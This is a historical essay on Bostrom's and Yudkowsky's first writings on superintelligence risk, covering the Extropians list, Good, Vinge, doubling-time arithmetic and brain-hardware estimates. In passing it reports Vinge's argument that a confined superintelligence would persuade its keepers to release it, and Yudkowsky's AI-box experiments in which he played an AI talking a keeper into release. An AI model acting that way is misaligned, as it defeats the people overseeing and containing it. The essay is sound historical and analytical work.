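# The first writings on superintelligence risk by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996–2002

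## The authors, the Extropians list and the dated documents

In the late 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began publishing on such minds in November 1996, and Bostrom in April 1997. By the end of 2002 they had written about AI that redesigns itself, whether a much smarter mind would be moral, and how to give an AI benevolent goals ("Friendly AI", in Yudkowsky's phrase). Bostrom had also defined existential risks as dangers that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Much of today's argument about the dangers of AI goes back to these texts. Both men belonged to the same email discussion list, so it is not obvious which of them had a given idea first, or whether other members had it before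 either.

In 1996 Yudkowsky was a self-taught teenager in the United States with no academic post. The wiki biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives his birth year as 1979, so he was at most seventeen when he sent the list a message headed *Sites* (1996) on 18 November 1996. In it he announced two web pages "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". "Staring into the Singularity" was about minds too far above ours for us to comprehend. "Algernon's Law" was a guide to raising human intelligence, based on the maxim that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage.

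Bostrom, a Swede, was a doctoral student in the Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method at the London School of Economics. His manner was much more academic. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he proposed that philosophers take up prediction, because technical progress was turning some old philosophical puzzles into urgent empirical questions. Early in 1998 he and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and the two founders wanted a form of it that academics could respect.

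### The Extropians list

The Extropians were the transhumanists whom the founders of the new association partly had in mind. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces them to *Extropy* magazine, which Max More and Tom Morrow launched in 1988, and to the Extropy Institute, which they founded in 1992. "Extropy" was their metaphorical opposite of entropy. More (1996) used it in *The Extropian Principles*, which he posted for newer subscribers, to stand for intelligence, energy, growth and several other good things. Bostrom lists the movement's principles as boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which is a libertarian idea. Anyone who claimed on the list that a technology might kill everybody was therefore arguing with people who had adopted optimism as a principle.

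*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a 2026 post about a search tool for the old messages, puts the mailing list's first archive at about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Members included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Eric Drexler, who had made the case for molecular nanotechnology, machines that build structures atom by atom. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More counts both Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants. Bostrom says that the quality of the posts varied, "putting it mildly", and that the best of them were in some respects far ahead of anything in print. A later reader who went through the archive for *A double feature on the Extropians* was surprised at how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk was already there in 1996.

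The public archive is incomplete, which matters for any claim about who came first. In June 1999 Yudkowsky was horrified to hear that nobody had kept the old posts. He wrote much of his reply in capitals and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, saying that the list had begun in 1991 or 1992 and that he had practically all of it. The publicly available posts cover a shorter period. On 25 July 1996 More wrote that the list had just moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing on the archive. Luke Muehlhauser used the archive for *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a history of early ideas about AI risk, and took the posts from before 1998 to be private. In a comment under that history, the list member who had put up a public mirror of the archive replied that it also holds posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked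 what the restriction was supposed to be.

The archive's end date is also uncertain. According to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, one archive covers 1996 to 2003 and the successor list's archive starts in October 2003. But a reader of the 2026 post says there is a gap of about a year and a half between the mirror and the successor, which would mean the mirrored posts stop in the spring of 2002. So the absence of an idea from the public archive before the middle of 1996 is weak evidence that no member had voiced it.

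### Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity

Much of what subscribers argued about on the list came from two older texts. The first was *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the statistician Irving John Good, then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good opens the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

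Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

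Good's definition establishes only that an ultraintelligent machine could design one better machine, since a machine superior at every intellectual task is superior at design. An explosion also requires each gain in intelligence to produce a large enough further gain in design ability, which no definition can guarantee. If the gains shrink fast enough from one generation to the next, the series levels off. Good doesn't argue for his condition about control either, but states it in a subordinate clause and moves on. The condition is easily dropped when the passage is quoted, as in Bostrom's 2005 history, which stops at "need ever make", one clause before it.

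Alan Turing had a similar worry before Good. Muehlhauser cites Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip our powers and at some stage take control. He also cites a 1959 text in which Good already describes the intelligence explosion.

Readers in the 1990s were more likely to meet Good's argument in an essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge first published the idea in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The version usually cited is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium in March 1993. It quoted Good at length, including his condition about docility, and gave the event its lasting name.

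Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the further future impossible to extrapolate. He noted that John von Neumann had used the word before him, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. But he thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He saw four ways it could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected it within thirty years, based on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

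Vinge argued for a runaway by analogy. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals, and it could work on creating the next mind. Vinge acknowledged ways this could fail to happen. If single neurons computed far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might level off.

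In the abstract he asks whether such progress is avoidable and, if not, whether events can "be guided so that we may survive." He answers that it is unavoidable, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

Vinge found guidance almost as hard. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, by physical barriers or by rules, so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of his own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that would lead to his release. He also argued that any rules in the machine's mind strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival.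 Both arguments have force, but the first depends on the keepers acting on the advice they get, and the second on nobody being able to enforce a common standard on all competitors.

Vinge thought people could still influence the starting conditions. Humans are "the initiators", he wrote, and even the largest avalanche starts from something small, although it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. He had some hope for intelligence amplification, which would improve people through networks and interfaces, because it would let humans take part in what came next. By the end of the essay he had lost that hope. In *Technological Singularity*, another version with the same copyright year, Vinge (1993) admits that he had hoped for clearly safer approaches and found only more options. He thought amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from nothing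 might turn out kinder than one with a violent evolutionary past. Readers who took the essay seriously in 1996 had no answer from Vinge to the question of survival.

### The documents and their dates

Yudkowsky and Bostrom published in different ways, which affects how precisely one can date their writings. Bostrom printed his revision dates under the title. The header of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives 1997 for the first text, then lists a revision and four postscripts, the last from March 2008. The header now places him at Oxford, so it doesn't show where he was when he wrote the paper.

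Yudkowsky overwrote his pages when he revised them. His first essay survives as *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001), which a link directory dates to 27 May 2001, four and a half years after the announcement. *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998), has only a copyright year. *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), his short page on whether eternal life would be boring, has a full date. The book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001), now circulates in a reissue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which first published it under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute.

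The copyright year on a page of this kind may be earlier than some of the text. The copyright line of Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) gives 1999 and 2000. Just under the table of contents, Yudkowsky remarks that much of the document has become obsolete "since the creation of the Singularity Institute in July 2000", and that the Institute does not currently plan to develop its AI by an open-source method. The footer gives 25 April 2001 as the date of the last change, so he wrote the remark between July 2000 and that date. The body of the same file still contains the older plan for open-source development. A last-modified date sets the latest possible date for every sentence in a copy, but showing that a sentence is older requires an earlier copy or an email that quotes it.

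The table gives the principal texts by the two men on these subjects, in order of first appearance.

| First appearance | Author and text | Later revisions and surviving version |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1996 | Yudkowsky, *Staring into the Singularity* and *Algernon's Law* | *Staring* survives as version 1.2.5, of 27 May 2001 |
| 9 April 1997 | Bostrom, *Predictions from Philosophy?* | Modified 21 October 1997 and 19 September 1998; the last of these survives |
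| 1997 | Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | In a journal in 1998; revised 25 October 1998; postscripts 1998, 2000, 2005 and 2008; two wordings survive |
| 1998 or earlier | Yudkowsky, *Coding a Transhuman AI* | Version 2 in existence by 25 April 2001 |
| 1998 | Yudkowsky, *Singularity Analysis* | Survives with a 1998 copyright line |
| September 1998 | Yudkowsky, posts in the list's debate on Vinge's Singularity | Survive in the list archive |
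| 1999 | Yudkowsky, *Frequently Asked Questions about the Meaning of Life* | Survives in web copies |
| 1999 or 2000 | Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity* | Survives as version 1.0.10, last modified 25 April 2001 |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* | Survives in the later reissue |
| 2001 | Bostrom, *Existential Risks* | In a journal in 2002; the journal text survives |
| 25 January 2002 | Yudkowsky, *Singularity Fun Theory* | Survives on his site, marked as obsolete |
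| March and July 2002 | Yudkowsky, AI-box experiments: he played an AI trying to talk a human keeper into releasing it | Results public; transcripts withheld |
| 2002 | Yudkowsky, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* | Survives as a chapter in a book of 2007 |

### Kinds of evidence

A writer has priority for an idea if they made the earliest surviving dated statement of it among the texts compared. Priority is only weak evidence of who influenced whom. For example, Yudkowsky could have priority over Bostrom for an idea that both picked up from a third person on the Extropians list in 1995, a year whose posts the public cannot read.

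A citation is stronger evidence. If one man cites the other's text, he must have known of it by the date of the version that contains the citation. If he kept revising the page, that version may date from years after the page first went up.

In the acknowledgements of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom thanks Finney, Hanson, Carl Feynman, Anders Sandberg and Peter McCluskey for suggestions. His history includes Finney, Hanson and Sandberg among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-nineties transhumanist scene. The acknowledgements firmly connect the paper to the circle around the Extropians list, but not to any particular message, and they don't show what each person's suggestions changed.

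A recorded exchange, in which Bostrom or Yudkowsky replies to a dated message from the other, is the best available evidence that one had read the other. The richest case is the list's debate on the Singularity in September 1998. A selection of fifteen posts from it, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), includes two by Yudkowsky from 18 September and two by Vinge. Even here the dates need care, because Finney's opening post is dated 7 September, but he says at the top that he had already sent the same text to the list on 21 July. Clocks can also be wrong, and the header dates in one folder of the archive, *Extropians*, run to February 2036.

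When Bostrom and Yudkowsky share an idea that appears in an older text both could have read, the simplest explanation is a common source. Good and Vinge are the obvious candidates. For instance, Bostrom writes of what "has been called" weak superintelligence, an intellect with roughly human abilities that runs much faster. Vinge had described the same thing in 1993 as "weak superhumanity". If the idea also appears in Yudkowsky's writing, there is no need to suppose that either man got it from the other.

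Independent invention means that two people reached an idea without contact or a shared source. It is the hardest of these to establish because one has to rule out every other route, which is close to impossible among people who read the same list. Members were aware of the problem at the time. In the middle of the September debate, Yudkowsky (1998) retold the quarrel in the style of the King James Bible in *Singularity debate*. He wrote that the Singularity appeared to men from afar, and "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it".

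## The Singularity in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay

In his announcement of 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky summed up "Staring into the Singularity" in three claims: beings smarter than humans are utterly incomprehensible to us, discussing life after the Singularity is futile, and the "Interim Meaning Of Life" is to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. His move from what people cannot know to what they should do is the weakest step in the essay.

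Others were writing about the Singularity at the same time. Dan Clemmensen's "Paths to the Singularity", dated 20 April 1996, set out to define the event and describe how it could happen. Clemmensen thought he had lost it until Broderick, who had kept a copy, posted it (Broderick 2002, *Paths to the Singularity*).

Yudkowsky credited the idea of the Singularity to Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he told the list that he had grown up wanting to wander through his favourite science fiction worlds as an upload, a mind transferred to a computer. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from the library and read on page 47 that history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He published the essay a few months later and, he wrote,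 "got large chunks of it wrong".

Yudkowsky told this story almost two years later, as a conversion story, so some details may be embellished. But he had little to gain by crediting Vinge. By his account, he read *True Names* in 1996, probably around the middle of the year. The only question the account leaves open is what he added to Vinge's ideas.

### What survives from 1996

What he added is hard to determine because the surviving copies of the essay are all later versions. In the comments on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a list on the forum LessWrong, one reader asks how a 1996 essay can mention the Singularity Institute, which dates from 2000. Another replies that the earliest copy they can find is one Yudkowsky updated in 2000 with links to the Institute's website.

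Two passages in the surviving version of the essay, 1.2.5, are known to date from 1996, because Yudkowsky quoted them on 3 December of that year, fifteen days after the announcement. One defines smartness and the other describes what he called a Perceptual Transcend. The quotations appear in a thread called *Singularity-worship*, where he defended his ideas against attacks from other subscribers. The rest of the essay could date from any time up to May 2001, so his posts in that thread are better evidence of what else he believed in 1996.

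### The argument from smartness

Yudkowsky defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. All of these depend on its "semantic primitives", the units of thought it takes in at once without assembling them. He compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap between P and NP in complexity theory. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in reasonable time, and NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in reasonable time. In the same way, people can follow many proofs they could never have found.

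Yudkowsky defined a Perceptual Transcend as a change in which the structures that one generation of minds has to assemble become the basic units of the next generation's thinking. Everything that was merely comprehensible becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything that took invention becomes obvious. He wrote that a mind one such step beyond us could perceive the whole of human knowledge in a single flash, as we now see a picture. He regarded one step as a Singularity for all practical purposes.

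Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer, given "a hell of a lot of computing power", because one could automate the assembled structures and treat them as units. Even if no new kind of thought appeared, the new mind could build structures of the old kind out of these larger units. He admitted that he had invented the concept in about thirty seconds. It describes well what being much smarter might be like, but the engineering claim has very little support, because automating the structures of human thought requires knowing what they are, and computing power does not provide that knowledge.

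The day before, Yudkowsky had given the list a shorter argument with three premises, each drawn from his own experience:

1. From reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he knew that the work of somebody smarter than you is almost impossible to comprehend.
2. From designing computer architectures, he knew that being smarter in an area makes progress there much faster.
3. From writing "Algernon's Law", he knew that the same holds for the work of enhancing intelligence.

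Yudkowsky concluded, "It follows that there will be a Singularity". As evidence that ability affects speed, he described a program he had written to simulate Life. He wrote it when, by his account, his creative abilities had switched off. The work took him days, and the program kept crashing. When he came back to it with his abilities restored, he removed all the bugs and doubled its speed in about fifteen minutes. He asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times.

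The last two premises imply a feedback loop in which smarter people make faster progress at making people smarter. This is Good's loop with human brains in place of machines, and it has the same gap, since the premises don't rule out that the gains shrink. The anecdote about the program doesn't fill this gap, because it compares one programmer on bad days and good days, and a second attempt at a program is usually faster anyway.

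Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, made this objection within hours. He wrote that the curve need not keep going up and "could plateau at some universal point". He illustrated this with three imaginary programming languages from Hofstadter's book. BlooP can run only loops whose length is fixed in advance. FlooP has no such limit and can compute anything that any computer can. GlooP would be more powerful still, but there is probably no such thing. Sullivan suggested that humans may already be at the level of FlooP. If so, the Powers, Yudkowsky's name for superhuman minds, would be vastly better at inventing things, but we could still understand the results, at least in theory.

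Yudkowsky replied that this kind of equivalence was irrelevant in practice, because human brains would need billions of years of labour to simulate a Power's thoughts. On 9 December Sullivan treated the reply as a concession. Yudkowsky had conceded the principle, but he was right that a thought which takes a billion years to follow is of no use to humans. The exchange does undermine the word "utter" in the announcement, because a person who cannot reproduce a Power's reasoning may still be able to understand what it has built or what it wants.

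### The shrinking doubling times

The best-known part of the essay is its opening, but none of the dated documents from 1996 contains it. The 2001 copy begins by asking what happens, if computing speeds double every two years, "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a blog post from October 2005 (Papworth 2005), quotes the lines that follow from Yudkowsky's site. In his posts of 2 to 4 December 1996, Yudkowsky based his argument for the Singularity on intelligence and never mentioned doubling times, which is weak evidence that he added the passage later.

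In his 1993 NASA talk, copied on the web as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge saw no reason why smarter entities should not create still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He gave no arithmetic for this idea, which Yudkowsky turned into a series of ever-shorter doubling times. Yudkowsky started from the premise that computing speed doubles every two years. Because people's work produces the doubling, he reasoned, speed really doubles every two years of work. Once the workers are AIs running on the computers they are improving, speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work, which take less and less calendar time as the computers get faster.

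So the first doubling after AIs reach human level takes two years, the next takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and six weeks. The sum is finite:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After *n* doublings, the time left is 4/2ⁿ years. Ten doublings make the AIs about a thousand times faster and leave a day and a half. Twenty make them about a million times faster and leave two minutes. If the AIs benefit from each small improvement at once, instead of waiting for the next full doubling, their speed *s* grows as d*s*/d*t* = (ln 2 / 2)*s*² and becomes infinite after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, years rather than four.

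Yudkowsky extrapolated from the computers of the time and projected that they would match an estimate of the brain's raw processing power in 2021, adding that he would like to do it sooner. If the series had started then, it would have ended in 2025. But matching the brain's processing power only provides the hardware, and Yudkowsky himself told the list in December 1996 that faster computers do no good if we can't program them.

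The larger problem is the assumption that research time depends only on processor speed. Making a new chip also requires building equipment, running physical processes and testing the results, and faster thinking by the designers does not speed up any of these steps. Suppose that this physical work takes three months of the original two years and thinking takes the other twenty-one. The first doubling still takes two years, but no later doubling can take less than three months.

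| Speed compared with the start | Months elapsed if all research speeds up | Months elapsed if three months per doubling stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 | 24 |
| 4 times | 36 | 37.5 |
| 8 times | 42 | 45.8 |
| 16 times | 45 | 51.4 |
| 32 times | 46.5 | 55.7 |
| about 1,000 times | just under 48 | 72 |
| about 1 million times | two minutes short of 48 | 102 |

With the fixed three months, speed never becomes infinite, because the total time needed for successive doublings grows without limit. The mathematical singularity disappears, and growth settles down to one doubling every three months. That is still a sixteenfold increase each year, and people living through it might not care about the difference. The speed-up remains substantial unless the fixed part is a large share of the original two years. If the fixed part were a full year, a thousandfold gain would take about twelve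 years, compared with twenty at the ordinary rate.

The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes *r* times as much research as the last, the total time is 4/(2 − *r*) years. With *r* at 1.5, it is eight years instead of four. Once *r* reaches 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed and the series never converges. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats this as the central question and calls it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves by using its improved abilities on itself.

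Yudkowsky also came to doubt that computing power was what limited chip research. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines giving Intel's engineers much faster or slower computers, and guesses that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to seventeen or nineteen. This doesn't refute the original argument, which was about researchers who *are* programs, not people who use them. But it does show that one can't infer the effect of faster thinking from the historical trend. The engineers who produced that trend were using better computers every year, so it doesn't measure what researchers with constant tools would achieve.

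Greater speed also doesn't imply an equal gain in ability. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, points out that the playing strength of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. The comparison is a little unfair because the chess rating scale is logarithmic, with each extra 100 points multiplying the odds of winning by roughly the same factor. Still, the doubling series doesn't establish how much smarter a million-times-faster AI would be.

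Even if all the assumptions held, an infinite speed would only mark the point where the model stops applying. It would also be a singularity in the mathematician's sense, not Vinge's. In July 2001 Yudkowsky complained to the list that people confused the two. His example was a curve that fits world population and goes to infinity in 2029, but has nothing to do with intelligence. The May 2001 version of his essay makes that confusion easy. On his website Yudkowsky now says that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the regular doubling of transistors on a chip.

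### Why hurry?

If we can't understand the minds that would exist after the Singularity, we can't know that they will do us any good. That ignorance is as much a reason to wait as to hurry. To conclude that we should reach the Singularity "as fast as possible", Yudkowsky needed a further premise about its value.

On 2 December Yudkowsky divided problems into those that people have to solve before the Singularity, such as artificial intelligence, and those that they can leave to the Powers. He put the questions of whether the Singularity is a good thing and whether the Powers will be ethical in the second group. For present purposes, he wrote, people needed only the answers "Almost certainly" and "of course". But these answers are substantive claims about life after the Singularity, which he had called futile to discuss.

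The Interim Meaning is a better argument. Yudkowsky explained on 3 December that most of our goals are subgoals, which we pursue for the sake of some other goal. The meaning of life would be a goal that justifies itself. He could not work out what it was, so he adopted the interim goal of finding it through the Singularity, since smarter minds would be better at finding it. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require guessing what the answer will be.

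The argument assumes that the question of life's meaning has an answer. Eric Watt Forste, whom Yudkowsky quoted by permission on 11 December, objected that "self-justifying" was an empty term, because justification is a relation between two different things. Even if there is an answer, the argument gives a reason to reach the Singularity, but not to reach it quickly. If ten more years of preparation made the new minds more likely to find the meaning of life and act on it, the same goal would be a reason to take the ten years.

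In 1996 Yudkowsky came closest to explaining how delay might be dangerous when he ranked technologies. He put enhancing human intelligence first, followed by nanotechnology, faster computers and, last, AI, which he doubted that any unenhanced human could design. He warned that nanotechnology would "turn the Earth into gray goo", a mass of self-copying machines that have consumed everything else. He thought enhanced humans could be ready in two years and would be able to handle the rest. The danger of what might happen in the meantime is a real reason to hurry to enhance human intelligence, but not to build smarter machines.

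Sandberg warned in the thread that the concept of the Singularity could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky found this incredible, because to him the Singularity meant that people could stop worrying about the far future and get on with the work at hand. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) described a professor who was breeding more efficient chickens. After reading and liking the 1996 essay, the professor said that perhaps he would retire, since everything he did was going to be obsolete anyway. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by pointing out that better chickens would feed more people and so help bring the Singularity about, but he conceded the point to Sandberg.

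### Danger in the material of 1996

Neither the announcement nor the two passages that certainly date from 1996 describe superintelligence as dangerous. It is unknown whether the rest of the original essay did. The danger does come up in the thread, mostly because other people raised it. Sullivan asked how much the Powers would value his life, and remarked that to him the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. He also joked about a superhuman mind that destroys the world for a trivial and perfectly comprehensible purpose: somebody turns the Earth into gray goo, organises the goo into a new brain for himself and uses it to solve a game of FreeCell.

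Late on 2 December Yudkowsky admitted he could not disprove the idea of Powers "not bound by ethics". He expected a sufficiently smart mind to question all its goals and therefore start looking for the meaning of life. He thought whether it would obey what it found depended on how far it could redesign itself. He believed any Power smart enough to threaten humanity would obey, but called this "just my professional opinion".

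The next day he sounded more confident. He wrote that the Powers would be ethical and that "they won't knock us off". If human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it, and if human lives had none, then ethically speaking he didn't care "if we get ground up for spare atoms". He took the risk of interfering most seriously. Building in something like the Laws of Robotics, the rules of obedience in Isaac Asimov's stories, might stop a Power from following its ethical conclusions and could backfire "in a major, major way".

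On 4 December Yudkowsky told a critic not to confuse his account of smartness with his account of ethics. He wrote that smartness is the ability to solve a problem, while ethics concerns which problem to solve. This distinction makes a dangerous superintelligence conceivable, since a mind could be very good at solving problems and still choose the wrong ones. Yudkowsky did not see the distinction as a threat, because he believed that a smart enough mind would arrive at the right goals by itself.

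In his September 1998 post about *True Names*, Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would keep them from taking us apart for spare atoms. They might do so simply for efficiency, even if we posed no threat to them. He remained as keen on the Singularity as before, and wrote that his dedication to it hardly changed as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0% and 90%. Some generation would eventually have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction, he argued, so "Why push it off, even if we could?" The obvious answer is that a later generation might know how to improve the odds.

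## Superintelligence and its date in Bostrom's 1997 paper

Yudkowsky's early writing argued that people should hurry towards the Singularity. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" Bostrom set out a case for believing that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century. Two versions of the paper survive: version 1.1, which Bostrom (1997) dated 10 December, and the text he revised in October 1998.

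Both wordings include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence must far surpass the cleverest people. A superintelligence could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or even living brain tissue. In the revised text Bostrom also leaves open whether it is conscious, and he rules out companies and the scientific community. These can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and a human brain beats them in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Without this exclusion, one could claim that superintelligence had existed for centuries. A chess computer doesn't qualify either, because it beats people in only one field.

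Some of these additions predate the revision. In *FAQ*, posted to the Extropians list on 4 August 1998, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence in a way that left open whether it would be conscious, and he mentioned a distinction between weak and strong superintelligence.

### The hardware estimate

Bostrom first estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain. He multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses (connections) per neuron, the signals per second at each synapse and the bits in each signal:

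10¹¹ × 5×10³ × 10² × 5 = 2.5×10¹⁷

Bostrom gave the result as 10¹⁷ and thought the true value could not be much higher. It might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need to copy that redundancy.

Bostrom based the lower figure on the work of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, which detects edges and movement in images, as robot vision programs can also do. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina makes about a million detections per image and handles about ten images a second, so matching it would take about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

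The last step is the least secure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier calculation that also started from 10⁹ for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave him 10¹³. Bostrom defended using the retina by arguing that it is probably no more redundant than the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of the higher processing. If anything, he expected evolution to have optimised simple tasks like finding edges more thoroughly than more complex ones. But Moravec's method depends on knowing what the retina computes, and nobody had comparable knowledge of the cortex.

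Bostrom converted these figures into dates using Moore's law, with computing power doubling every 12 or 18 months. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5×10¹² operations per second. The table shows when supercomputers would reach each figure.

| Operations per second | Doublings needed | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if power doubles every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
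|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ (as Bostrom prints it) | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5×10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's later pair of dates fits the unrounded figure rather than the one he printed, and his 2008 is a year later than the arithmetic gives. Neither error matters much, because with exponential growth even a thousandfold mistake about the brain shifts the date by only ten doublings, or ten to fifteen years. A possible objection was that the simulation would have to track signal timing to a thousandth of a second, ten times more finely than he had assumed. He replied that this would add only three to five years to the upper estimate.

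A mistake about the growth itself would be much more serious. Bostrom wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or past 2012, and both of his dates for the upper figure are later than that. He cited new materials, chips with more layers and machines with many processors as support for continued growth, but he admitted that studies of what is physically possible don't show when it will happen. He warned that his dates were for the best supercomputers in the world, and that AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for comparable machines. A decade after 2024 is 2034, just outside the first third of the century.

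The hardware forecast was accurate at its lower end. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10¹⁴ operations per second, exceeding Moravec's figure. The record speed had doubled about every twelve and a half months since the 1997 record. But he noted that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

The same postscript casts doubt on the upper figure. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail, in real time, on a computer performing 2.28×10¹³ operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2×10¹⁹ for a whole brain, a hundred times his original upper estimate. That seems too low, since scaling up to his paper's figure of 10¹¹ neurons gives 2.3×10²⁰. His original estimate could still be right if a simulation can leave out most of the detail inside each neuron. Bostrom called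 this "a good bet", but in 1997 he had no way to test it.

### Fifteen years for the software

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program, and Bostrom doubted that people could write one by hand. His example of that approach was CYC, an encyclopedia-like knowledge base to which a team had been adding facts and rules of thumb for more than a decade. He preferred to copy the basic principles of the brain and let the machine learn as a child does. This would require powerful enough hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial network and plenty of sensory input. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already supply the input.

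Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them. One candidate was the Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. He was less hopeful about backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its connections. He wrote that it worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. He was wrong about scaling, as developers now use backpropagation to train large language models with billions of adjustable connections.

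The initial network worried him more. If each ability of the brain depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, neuroscientists would have to work out an enormous number of circuits before anyone could copy them. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect something simpler:

- When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features.
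- People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.
- The cortex has much the same structure in all its regions, and even in different species.
- The step from apes to humans took too little time for evolution to have added much detailed content.

This is good evidence that the cortex is flexible, but much weaker evidence that the whole brain is simple to copy. The argument from evolution covers only what humans have and apes lack, and the ape brain had far longer to evolve. Bostrom himself mentioned that no other region can take over from the hippocampus, without which people can't learn new facts.

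Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012, and called this "a wild guess". He based it mainly on the field's progress over the previous fifteen years, since computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982.

The guess also fits poorly with the lower hardware figure. To use only 10¹⁴ operations, programmers would have to replace groups of a thousand neurons with something that needs much less computation. Bostrom conceded that people might learn how to do this only after they had simulated an entire brain, in which case the first human-level AI would need a computer nearer the upper figure. The earliest dates in the paper rely on the lower figure, so they require the most knowledge of neuroscience.

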